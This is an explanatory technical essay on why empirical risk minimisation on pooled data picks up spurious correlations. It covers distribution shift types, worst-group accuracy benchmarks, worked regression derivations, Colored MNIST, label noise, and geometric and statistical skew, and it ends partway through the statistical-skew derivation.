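# Why training on pooled data exploits spurious correlations, and what domain adaptation and robust optimisation can do about it

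## Pooled data, environments and kinds of shift

A supervised learning model learns from examples paired with the right answer, called the label, and then predicts the labels of new inputs. It tends to do well when the new inputs arise under the same conditions as the training examples, and it can fail badly when they don't. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the failure with a thought experiment in which someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. It then misclassifies cows on a sandy beach, even in pictures that a person would find easy.

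The link between landscape and animal is a spurious correlation because it helps prediction in the training data but does not hold elsewhere. Two families of methods try to handle such changes. Domain adaptation trains a model for one new setting, using data from that setting. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest expected loss over a chosen set of distributions, called the uncertainty set, instead of the average loss.

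The cow-and-camel network is sometimes cited as a real experiment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) credits it to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), but in that paper the researchers instead ran a few photographs of cows through a commercial tagging service. It returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for an alpine pasture, but "cow" was not among the top five tags for two seaside photographs. Their main experiment used motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on images from ten sites had an error of 19% on other days at those sites and 41% at nine new ones. The mix of species was similar, so that probably doesn't explain the gap. Background may not be the whole explanation either. When the researchers cropped each image to the animal, the errors fell to 8% and 20%, but the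 error was still more than twice as high at new sites.

### Environments and pooled training

An environment, or domain, is one set of conditions under which data are collected, such as a particular hospital, camera, country or year. Each environment $e$ has its own probability distribution $P_e(X, Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. What counts as an environment depends on the application. In the ten datasets of *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), the environments range from five hospitals to 120,084 molecular scaffolds.

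Standard training ignores all this. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) takes $n$ training examples and a loss function $\ell$, which measures how wrong a prediction is, and picks the model $f$ with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Pooled ERM trains on examples merged from several environments without a record of their origin. If environment $e$ supplies $n_e$ of the $n$ examples, its average loss has weight $n_e/n$ in the total. A hospital that sends ten times as many scans as another gets ten times the weight, whether or not it resembles the hospitals where the model will be used.

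The justification for ERM assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Practitioners often make this true by shuffling the data. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The original data came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be similar. Shuffling makes the test easier to pass and discards evidence about which patterns hold across writers. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in pasture and 90% in another's. The difference suggests that the background is not a reliable indicator of a cow. Pooling equal numbers of cows from the two countries leaves only the combined figure, 85%.

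### Causes, effects and interventions

To say which patterns should survive a change of environment, it helps to write down how the data arise. Take a simplified chain in which smoking ($X_1$) causes lung disease ($Y$, the label) and lung disease causes coughing ($X_2$), with every other route left out:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N_1, \qquad Y \leftarrow h(X_1, N_Y), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow k(Y, N_2)$$

Each of these structural equations gives the variable on the left as a function of its direct causes and independent random noise $N$. The arrow shows that the causes produce the variable, not the other way round.

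An intervention creates a new environment by replacing one or more of the equations and leaving the rest unchanged. If everybody takes a perfect cough suppressant, the third equation becomes $X_2 \leftarrow 0$. A model that diagnosed disease from coughing would then predict that nobody is ill, while a model that used smoking would be as accurate as before. A campaign against smoking, which changes the first equation, would alter how many people fall ill but not a given smoker's risk. Prediction in a new environment would be hopeless without some limit on interventions. Arjovsky and colleagues call an intervention valid if it leaves the label's average given its direct causes unchanged and keeps the label's noise within a finite range.

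A core feature has the same relation to the label in every environment under consideration. A spurious feature predicts the label in training, but that relation changes or vanishes in other environments. A causal predictor is more restricted than one that uses core features, because it uses only the direct causes of the label. For example, a shadow on a lung X-ray is an effect of pneumonia. If pneumonia produces the shadow in the same way at every hospital considered, the shadow is a core feature, but a causal predictor cannot use it.

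With images, the direction of the causal arrow isn't obvious. Ahuja and colleagues draw it from the animal's shape to the label, since a human annotator sees the shape and then writes "cow". In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) draw it the other way for recognition tasks, since objects cause what a camera records. Both are reasonable, because "label" can mean the annotator's tag or the animal itself, and the term "core feature" can be used with either meaning.

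A model usually computes a set of features, called its representation, from the raw input and then applies a final rule that turns them into a prediction. An invariant predictor is built on features for which the same final rule is optimal in every environment.

### The worst case over environments

Write $R_e(f)$ for the expected loss, or risk, of model $f$ in environment $e$. Someone who does not know where a model will be used may want to judge it by its worst environment:

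$$R_{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R_e(f)$$

OOD stands for "out of distribution". The maximum is over all the environments the model might face, including those that supplied no training data, so nobody can compute it from the training set. It also depends heavily on which environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ includes. Arjovsky and colleagues define this set broadly, allowing hypothetical environments such as one in which somebody has switched off the Sun. They state that, over the full set of valid interventions, a predictor has the lowest possible $R_{\text{OOD}}$ exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the label.

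They gave no proof, but Ahuja and colleagues proved a related result for squared loss. If certain features predict the label by the same rule in every environment, with the same leftover variance, then the invariant predictor built on them has the same error everywhere. If the remaining features add no information in at least one environment, no model can beat the invariant predictor there, so no model can have a lower worst-case error.

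The second assumption matters a lot. If no environment in the set makes the background useless, a model that ignores it may lose accuracy with no benefit. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) raise this doubt in their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, where they suggest that grass is often helpful context for recognising cows and that ignoring it may not be a good strategy overall.

### Four kinds of shift

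The source is the environment that supplies labelled training data, and the target is the environment where the model will be used. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factorises in two ways, $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$, and shifts are usually named according to which factor changes.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of inputs | The probability of the label given the input | A wildlife camera takes more pictures at night, but an expert would name the animal in any given picture as before. |
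| Label shift | The frequencies of the labels | The distribution of inputs given the label | Pneumonia spreads in winter, but patients who have it show the same symptoms as in summer. |
| Conditional shift | The probability of the label given the input | Nothing in particular | Psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, and the same symptoms now get a different name. |
| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of the groups | The distribution within each group | A model trained mostly on satellite images of the Americas receives images mostly of Africa. |

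Conditional shift is also called concept shift or concept drift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the examples of changing diagnostic criteria and regional differences in what Americans call soft drinks. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models in the Presence of Student Concept Drift* (2025) uses "concept drift" more narrowly, only for cases where the distribution of inputs stays fixed.

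The kinds of shift are less distinct than they appear in the table. Suppose that 80% of people with pneumonia cough, and 10% of everyone else. When one person in a thousand has pneumonia, someone with a cough has a 0.8% chance of having it. When an epidemic raises the rate to 5%, that chance rises to about 30%. This is a pure label shift, because coughing is as common as before within each group, but the conditional probability used to predict pneumonia from coughing has changed too. According to Lipton and colleagues, the covariate shift assumption suits problems where the inputs cause the label, and the label shift assumption suits those where the label causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms.

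The cow and camel problem can also involve either covariate or conditional shift. If the animal's shape determines the label in every photograph, the shift is covariate, because the probability of "cow" given the whole photograph stays the same and only the mix of photographs changes. Ahuja and colleagues show that ERM with unlimited data then learns the right rule. If shape leaves the label uncertain and the background happens to reduce that uncertainty in training, the shift is conditional. In the linear and polynomial models they analyse for this case, ERM continues to use the background however much data it gets.

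Conditional shift is the hardest kind to handle because the relation that the model has estimated changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) gives an extreme case, a two-class task in which the label probabilities are reversed in the target. The inputs can look identical in the source and the target, so unlabelled target data would not reveal the change. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), input shifts dominate in computer vision, where human labels are consistent from image to image, while conditional shifts are common in tabular data, where important variables are often missing.

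The definition of concept shift compares the probability of the label at the same input in two environments, but some inputs may occur in only one of them. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) therefore calls the existing definition ill-defined and proposes another. The new definition uses optimal transport to match source inputs to target inputs, moving them as little as possible overall, and then compares the label distributions of the matched inputs.

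Unlike the other kinds of shift, subpopulation shift describes the data as a mixture of groups. The source is $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$, the target is $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$, and only the weights differ. Koh and colleagues contrast it with domain generalisation, where the test environments are new, such as a hospital that contributed no training data. Real problems can mix the two. In their satellite data, the test images come from later years than the training images but from the same regions. Even across these familiar regions, one model's accuracy at classifying land use differed widely, at 55% for images from the Americas and 33% for those from Africa.

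### Three datasets and worst-group accuracy

Much of the evidence on spurious features comes from three datasets that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In each dataset, a group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 56 show waterbirds on land.

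CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The model must tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.

In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" and "nothing" appear disproportionately often in the contradictions. The training set has 206,175 examples in six groups, and the smallest group, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521.

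Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI are used together, but they don't all have the same kind of shift. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) separated spurious correlation from attribute imbalance, in which some attribute values are rare. They classed Waterbirds and CelebA under spurious correlation, but MultiNLI under attribute imbalance alone. A method that helps on MultiNLI may therefore be correcting for rare attribute values rather than spurious correlation.

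Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst:

$$\min_{g} \; P\big(f(X) = Y \mid \text{group } g\big)$$

Average accuracy can hide poor performance on a small group. Blond men make up less than 1% of the CelebA training images, so with the same proportions at test time, a model could misclassify all of them and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues found that a standard network trained by ERM had an average accuracy of 94.8% on CelebA but only 41.1% on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy is also a lower bound on accuracy for any mixture of the groups, since overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies. This bound holds as long as the distribution within each group stays the same.

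The measure needs enough test examples in the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds images themselves, so they could ensure this by showing each type of bird equally often on land and on water in the validation and test sets. They warn that tuning a model for its worst group would be noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training set, which is what most practitioners would have.

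### What each remedy needs to know

Pooled ERM needs only inputs and labels. Every remedy asks for something more.

Domain adaptation needs inputs from the target domain, though usually not their labels. A hospital, for example, can supply its own recent scans without paying anyone to diagnose them. Lipton and colleagues stress that adaptation is still impossible without an assumption about what the source and target have in common, such as covariate shift or label shift.

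Group-based robust training needs a group or environment label on each training example, though the finished model predicts from the input alone. Environment labels are often easy to get, because the hospital name or camera number comes with the file. Labels for a spurious attribute are harder to get, since somebody has to suspect the attribute and then mark it on thousands of examples. Ye and colleagues call the availability of group labels a strong assumption in practice, and note that many methods which avoid these labels in training still use a small group-labelled set to choose the final model.

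Invariance methods, the best known being invariant risk minimisation, need labelled data from several distinct environments but no data from the target. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that, without target data, one has to assume that some regularity in the training environments carries over to the new one. The environments must also differ in a useful way. Two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them does not show what varies. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset on an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation that the method is meant to find.

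## How pooling two environments puts weight on the wrong variable

Arjovsky and colleagues use a small regression problem to show how pooled ERM goes wrong. It has the same causal chain as smoking, lung disease and coughing, but all three variables are now numbers. $X_1$ causes the label $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, s), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, s), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

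Each $\mathcal{N}(0, v)$ is a separate draw of Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $v$. The two training environments have $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. The task is to find the linear rule $aX_1 + bX_2$ that predicts $Y$ with the lowest mean squared error.

The causal predictor is $\hat{Y} = X_1$. It cannot predict the noise in $Y$, so its mean squared error is $s$, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. $X_2$ predicts $Y$ much better in training, because it differs from $Y$ only by noise of variance 1. Even the crude rule $\hat{Y} = X_2$ has an error of 1 in both environments.

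### The regression in one environment

Least squares picks the weights that leave the prediction error uncorrelated with each input. Since every variable here has mean zero, this gives two conditions, called the normal equations:

$$a\,\text{Var}(X_1) + b\,\text{Cov}(X_1, X_2) = \text{Cov}(X_1, Y)$$
$$a\,\text{Cov}(X_1, X_2) + b\,\text{Var}(X_2) = \text{Cov}(X_2, Y)$$

$X_1$ has variance $s$. Both $Y$ and $X_2$ contain one copy of $X_1$, so its covariance with each of them is also $s$. $Y$ has variance $2s$, which makes the variance of $X_2$ equal to $2s + 1$ and its covariance with $Y$ equal to $2s$. The equations become

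$$sa + sb = s, \qquad sa + (2s+1)b = 2s$$

Subtracting the left equation from the right one gives $(s+1)b = s$, and the left one also implies $a + b = 1$. So

$$a = \frac{1}{s+1}, \qquad b = \frac{s}{s+1}$$

With $s = 10$, the weights are about 0.09 on $X_1$ and 0.91 on $X_2$, and with $s = 20$ they are about 0.05 and 0.95. A regression on $X_2$ alone also gives a different weight in each environment, $2s/(2s+1)$, while a regression on $X_1$ alone gives a weight of exactly 1 in both. Someone who analysed the environments separately could notice this difference.

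The weight on $X_2$ depends on the noise in $Y$ and not on the spread of $X_1$, because $X_2$ is useful only for the part of $Y$ that $X_1$ leaves unexplained. If the noise in $Y$ has variance $v$, the same steps give $b = v/(v+1)$ whatever the variance of $X_1$.

### The pooled solution

With equal samples from the two environments, each pooled variance or covariance is the average of the two separate ones. They all depend linearly on $s$, so the pooled equations are the same as before with $s = 15$:

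$$15a + 15b = 15, \qquad 15a + 31b = 30$$

Subtracting gives $16b = 15$, so the pooled rule is

$$\hat{Y} = \tfrac{1}{16}X_1 + \tfrac{15}{16}X_2$$

Changing the proportions of the two environments makes little difference to the weight on $X_2$. If the average of $s$ over the pool is $\bar{s}$, this weight is $\bar{s}/(\bar{s}+1)$, which lies between 10/11 and 20/21 for any mixture. Adding a third environment of equal size with $s = 0.1$ would only lower it to 0.91.

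The result also follows from a general formula for least squares that Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, give for a single environment. Applied to the pooled data, it is

$$\beta_{\text{pooled}} = \beta^* + \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[X\varepsilon]$$

where $\beta^*$ holds the causal weights, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\varepsilon$ is the noise in $Y$. In the example $\beta^*$ is $(1, 0)$. $X_1$ is uncorrelated with the noise, but $X_2$ has a covariance of 15 with it, and the correction comes to $(-15/16, 15/16)$. So a correlation between $X_2$ and the noise distorts the weight on $X_1$ too.

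The correction vanishes only if the correlations with the noise cancel across environments. For example, suppose that $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise in one environment and $-Y$ plus noise in the other, with everything else the same. Pooling equal samples then gives $X_2$ a weight of zero, but we can't rely on such cancellation. Fan and colleagues add that the problem appears to persist under penalised least squares, which discourages large weights.

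### How the pooled rule does elsewhere

As long as $X_2$ is still $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, the pooled rule's error is one sixteenth of the noise in $Y$ minus fifteen sixteenths of the noise in $X_2$, so its mean squared error is $(s + 225)/256$. The table compares this with the mean squared errors of the causal rule and of a rule that always predicts zero.

| Conditions | Pooled rule | Causal rule | Always zero |
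|---|---|---|---|
| Training mixture ($s = 10$ and $s = 20$) | 0.94 | 15 | 30 |
| $X_2$ becomes independent noise of variance 31, $s = 15$ | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| $s$ falls to 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Somebody fixes $X_2$ at one million, $s = 15$ | $8.8 \times 10^{11}$ | 15 | 30 |

In the second row, $X_2$ has the same variance as in the pooled training data, so a check on $X_2$ alone might well miss the change. Yet the pooled rule is now much worse than using no inputs, with an error of $\tfrac{225}{256}(15 + 31) + 15 \approx 55.4$.

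The third row shows a milder failure. The equation for $X_2$ is unchanged and the task has become much easier, but the pooled rule's error falls only slightly because the rule passes most of the noise in $X_2$ on to its predictions.

However, if $X_2$ keeps its equation, the pooled rule has a lower error than the causal rule whenever $s$ is above 15/17, or about 0.88. Over all environments with $s$ up to 20, the pooled rule's worst error would be 0.96, against 20 for the causal rule. Arjovsky and colleagues favour the causal rule because they also allow $X_2$ to take any constant value, which makes the worst-case error of any rule that uses $X_2$ unbounded.

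### Why more of the same data does not help

The pooled rule has the lowest average error of any linear rule on the training mixture. If the test data came from that mixture, using the causal rule instead of the pooled rule would make the error sixteen times as large. ERM works as intended here, and the mistake is to assume that the test data will resemble the training data.

More samples from the same two environments would only make the estimates of 1/16 and 15/16 more precise. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) calls variables like $X_2$, which help predict the noise in the pooled data, "endogenously spurious". Including one makes the estimate inconsistent, meaning it does not approach the causal weights however large the sample.

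Adding data from a different kind of environment can reduce the pooled rule's dependence on $X_2$ without eliminating it. If a third of the pool came from an environment where $s = 15$ and $X_2$ was independent noise of variance 31, the weight on $X_2$ would fall from 0.94 to 0.41, and the weight on $X_1$ would rise from 0.06 to 0.73.

The same problem appears in image classification. To make the Colored MNIST dataset, Arjovsky and colleagues labelled handwritten digits by whether they were below 5, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the resulting label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. As in the regression, the shape influences the label, which in turn influences the colour. In the pooled training data, the colour predicts the label correctly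 85% of the time and the shape 75%. When the two disagree, the colour is right about 65% of the time, so the best pooled classifier follows the colour and ignores the shape. A network trained by ERM was 87.4% accurate in training and 17.1% accurate in the test environment.

Ahuja and colleagues tested whether more data would help. They compared this dataset with a variant that has a covariate shift, in which they left the labels correct, coloured the digits at random and then mostly kept the images whose colour matched the label. The colour matches the label as often as before, but it adds nothing to what the shape already reveals. These are ERM's error rates in the test environment:

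| Training images | Colour depends on a noisy label | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.0% | 47.3% |
| 10,000 | 74.7% | 15.8% |
| 60,000 | 72.0% | 8.2% |

More data nearly solved the covariate shift problem but barely affected the noisy-label problem. With 60,000 images in each case, invariant risk minimisation had an error of 9.6% under covariate shift and 32.8% with noisy labels.

Their theory gives the same contrast. Suppose that the loss never exceeds $L$ and that ERM chooses from a finite set of $|\mathcal{H}|$ models. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, its expected loss on the training mixture is within $\nu$ of the lowest possible if the number of examples exceeds

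$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

Halving the permitted gap $\nu$ takes four times as many examples. The formula for the number of examples is the same with or without covariate shift, but the best rule for the training mixture is the right rule in other environments only under covariate shift. In that case, for a large set of models, invariant risk minimisation needs almost the same number of examples as training on pooled data, so neither method has a clear advantage.

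A bias that more data never removes can still be too small to matter. In one regression experiment, a hidden variable affected both the label and the spurious inputs. With 50 examples, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) had a much larger estimation error than invariant risk minimisation (1.48 against 0.59), but with 2,000 examples both errors were 0.07.

Pooling can also create a correlation that neither source has alone. Suppose that 10% of patients at one hospital have a disease and 50% at another, and that each hospital prints its own mark on its scans. The mark is useless within either hospital, but it predicts the disease in the pooled data. *When More is Less* (2023) examined the effect of adding a second hospital's data to the training set. Accuracy on the worst group fell in 43% of cases, even though the added data came from the hospital used for evaluation. The paper attributes these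 falls to spurious correlations introduced by the extra data.

### When pooled training is the right choice

Pooled ERM is a good choice under covariate shift if the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true probability of the label for every input. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a strong version of this. They studied maximum likelihood estimation, which is ERM with the negative log-probability of the correct label as the loss. Under certain regularity conditions, no method can have a better worst-case guarantee, up to a constant factor, even though maximum likelihood uses no target data. Its excess loss in the target is of the order of

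$$\frac{\text{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measure how much an example from the source or the target reveals about the parameters. In a regression through the origin with one input, the trace is the mean square of that input in the target divided by its mean square in the source. If this ratio is four, it takes four times as many examples to reach the same accuracy as with no shift.

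The theorem does not cover a misspecified model. Suppose the true relation is $Y = X^2$ and somebody fits a straight line. The best line has a slope of 1 on inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 on inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2. At $X = 2$ the first line predicts 1.8, but the true value is 4. The best line depends on the range of inputs even though the probability of the label given the input is the same in both ranges. Ge and colleagues show that weighting the source examples to resemble the target can be the better method in such cases.

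ERM can also succeed when one rule has zero error in every environment. If $Y$ has no noise in the regression example, the formula $b = v/(v+1)$ gives $X_2$ a weight of zero, and least squares recovers the causal rule from either environment. But *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that this guarantee holds for linear regression but not for linear classification. A classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary, so many classifiers that use a spurious feature can also have zero training error. Arjovsky and colleagues also warn that ERM may need data from many environments, because zero error on the training inputs doesn't guarantee zero error on inputs outside their range.

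It therefore matters where the labels come from. Arjovsky and colleagues think that consistent human labels explain much of ERM's success in supervised learning. If a scan's label instead comes from a biopsy, the scan may not fully determine it, and the relation between scan and label could change from one hospital to another. But Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues point out that human annotators may themselves rely on the background when the object in a photograph is blurred.

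ERM also has guarantees when the new environments come from the same population as the old ones, for example when the training hospitals are a random sample of all the hospitals that will use the model. According to *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022), with $n$ environments and $m$ examples from each, the gap between ERM and the best available model typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{mn} + 1/\sqrt{n}$. More scans from the same hospitals reduce only the first term, so it's better to recruit more hospitals. The guarantee covers average performance across hospitals, so the model may still do badly at a particular one.

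*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) analyses a repeated game in which an adversary keeps presenting new test distributions. When these distributions reweight the training groups, ERM or a version with added noise has the best possible worst-case guarantee. However, a guarantee for the repeated game does not imply that a model trained once will do well on its worst group.

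### Label noise

In the regression example, noise in $Y$ raises the weight on $X_2$ because $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$ and so carries information about that noise. But if somebody mistypes values of $Y$ at random after $X_2$ has formed, neither input is correlated with the mistakes, so the covariances in the normal equations and the pooled weights stay the same, given enough data.

When data is limited and a model is overparameterised, meaning large enough to fit every training example exactly, random labelling errors can still increase its use of spurious features. Qiao and Low (2024) show this in *Understanding Domain Generalization* for linear classifiers that can memorise examples through thousands of irrelevant inputs. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards the solution with the smallest weights overall, and each memorised example makes the weights larger.

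Suppose that the core feature always agrees with the true label and the spurious feature agrees with it in a share $\gamma$ of the $n$ examples. Random errors then flip a share $\eta$ of the labels. A classifier based on the core feature has to memorise the $n\eta$ flipped examples. One based on the spurious feature has to memorise $n[(1-\gamma)(1-\eta) + \gamma\eta]$, which is more by

$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

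With 1,000 examples and $\gamma = 0.99$, the core classifier has to memorise 0 examples and the spurious classifier 10 when all the labels are correct. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, they have to memorise 250 and 255, so noise halves the core feature's advantage from 10 examples to 5. If the core feature also needs larger weights than the spurious one, as a complicated shape might compared with a plain colour, the spurious classifier can end up with the smaller weights overall. Qiao and Low prove that this happens with high probability once the squared size of the core feature's weights exceeds that of the spurious feature's by at least a constant times the expression above.

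In the simulations with these values of $n$ and $\gamma$, a classifier trained on clean labels made almost no errors on the minority groups, where the spurious feature is misleading. Adding label noise raised its errors much more on those groups than on the majority. More data reduced the errors even with noisy labels, because the core feature's advantage grows with $n$. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, the best rule for the pooled data is itself the wrong one.

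The evidence from real images is weaker. Qiao and Low divided Waterbirds and CelebA into two environments with different shares of minority examples. When they made 10% of the training labels wrong, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 81.5% to 64.6% on Waterbirds and from 71.7% to 65.4% on CelebA. These drops alone do not show that the networks relied more on backgrounds or gender, because wrong labels can harm accuracy on every group. Methods that had resisted label noise on Colored MNIST did not consistently outperform ERM on these datasets. Qiao and Low suggest that networks already trained on other images need fewer training steps and so memorise less, and that a spurious attribute such as gender may be harder to learn than hair colour.

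## Why training uses a spurious feature it does not need

In the regression example, the pooled rule used $X_2$ because $X_2$ carried information about $Y$ that $X_1$ lacked. That does not explain failures where the core feature is enough by itself. In CelebA, for example, a portrait shows whether someone is blond, yet the standard network misclassified most of the worst group. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues showed that a classifier can use a spurious feature and still make no training errors, but this does not explain why training would produce such a classifier rather than one that ignores the feature.

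*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies the question on tasks designed to be as easy as possible. Each of the following conditions rules out a less basic reason for failure. The core features completely determine the label and have the same distribution in every environment. The spurious feature is a single number that takes one of two values in training and is independent of the core features within each class. The model receives the core and spurious features as separate inputs, so it does not have to disentangle them.

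Training still failed, for example when a linear classifier had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, with an extra input representing the background colour. The test images reversed the link between colour and label. The stronger the link had been in training, the lower the classifier's accuracy on these images.

### Four points that should cause no trouble

The simplest task of this kind has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and a core feature $x_c$ equal to $y$. The background $x_s$ equals $y$ with probability $p \ge 1/2$ and $-y$ otherwise, so all the data lie on four points. Examples whose background matches the label form the majority, and the rest form the minority.

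A linear classifier computes the score $w_c x_c + w_s x_s$ and predicts its sign. An example's margin is its score multiplied by its label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weight norm, $\sqrt{w_c^2 + w_s^2}$, of all the classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard classification loss, approaches the same decision boundary if it runs for long enough on data that a linear rule can separate.

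On the four points, the margin conditions for the majority and the minority are

$$w_c + w_s \geq 1, \qquad w_c - w_s \geq 1$$

Adding them gives $w_c \geq 1$, so the smallest weights are $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$. The max-margin classifier therefore ignores the background, however strong the correlation is. One minority example in a million would be enough, because every example has to meet the condition.

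### Geometric skew

Some real examples, such as a smudged digit or a half-hidden bird, are harder to classify, and a classifier needs larger weights to reach a margin of 1 on them. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm of the max-margin classifier grows with the number of training examples, both on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They do not explain the growth but suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. Since the minority group is much smaller than the whole dataset, a classifier can fit the minority alone with much smaller weights. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference in norm a geometric skew.

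For example, suppose that the core feature always has the right sign but varies in size. The hardest example in the majority has a core feature of size 0.1. The minority is too small to include such a hard case, and all its examples have a core feature of size 1. A classifier that uses only the core feature then needs a weight of 10. If it can also use the background, the conditions for the hardest examples are

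$$0.1\,w_c + w_s \geq 1, \qquad w_c - w_s \geq 1$$

The smallest weights that satisfy both constraints are $w_c = 1.82$ and $w_s = 0.82$, with a norm of 2.0 instead of 10. The background contributes most of the score on the hard majority examples, and the core weight is just large enough to outweigh it on the minority examples. If the backgrounds are reversed in a new environment, this classifier misclassifies every example whose core feature is smaller than 0.45 in magnitude, even though the sign of the core feature still gives the correct label every time.

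The general result compares two norms. Let $\|w_{\min}\|$ be the smallest norm with which the core features alone can give every minority example a margin of 1, and let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the smallest norm that does this for the whole training set. When the background takes the values $+1$ and $-1$, its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\leq\; w_s \;\leq\; \frac{1}{r} - 1, \qquad r = \frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}$$

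The upper bound on $w_s$ comes from comparing two norms. On minority examples the background counts against the right answer, so the core features must supply a margin of $1 + w_s$, which requires a norm of at least $(1 + w_s)\|w_{\min}\|$. A classifier that ignores the background needs a norm of $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, and the max-margin classifier's norm cannot be larger, so $1 + w_s$ is at most $1/r$.

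If the ratio $r$ is 0.01, the lower bound gives a background weight of at least 0.8. Reversing the background then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.6, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified. When the two norms are nearly equal, the upper bound forces the weight towards zero. The bounds are loose in between, and a ratio of 0.5 only places the weight between $-0.41$ and 1.

The theorem covers linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues argue informally that the same geometry explains some failures of ResNets, a common family of image networks. They added a line to CIFAR-10 images and made its colour match the class only in training, which reduced test accuracy by roughly 10% or more. In another experiment, they tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, with no link between tint and animal. Accuracy still fell by roughly 20% or more when all the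 test images were green. They trace this drop to a visually imperceptible correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels.

### Statistical skew

Gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier very slowly on the four points, and in practice training stops before reaching it. At the start, all the weights are zero and every example has the same loss, so the first step moves the weights along the average of $y$ times the input. This average is 1 for the core feature and $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ for the background. If 95% of the backgrounds match the label, the first step raises the background weight 90% as much as the core weight.

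The later steps barely undo this. Under the exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss here, the weights follow

$$\frac{dw_c}{dt} = e^{-w_c}\left(p\,e^{-w_s} + (1-p)\,e^{w_s}\right), \qquad \frac{dw_s}{dt} = e^{-w_c}\left(p\,e^{-w_s} - (1-p)\,e^{w_s}\right)$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. The background weight stops growing when the two terms in its equation balance, at $w_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{p}{1-p}$, and it never returns to zero. The core weight goes on growing, but only as fast as the logarithm of $t$. The relative weight of the background therefore falls roughly as

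$$\frac{w_s}{w_c} \approx \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln\left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;t\right)}$$

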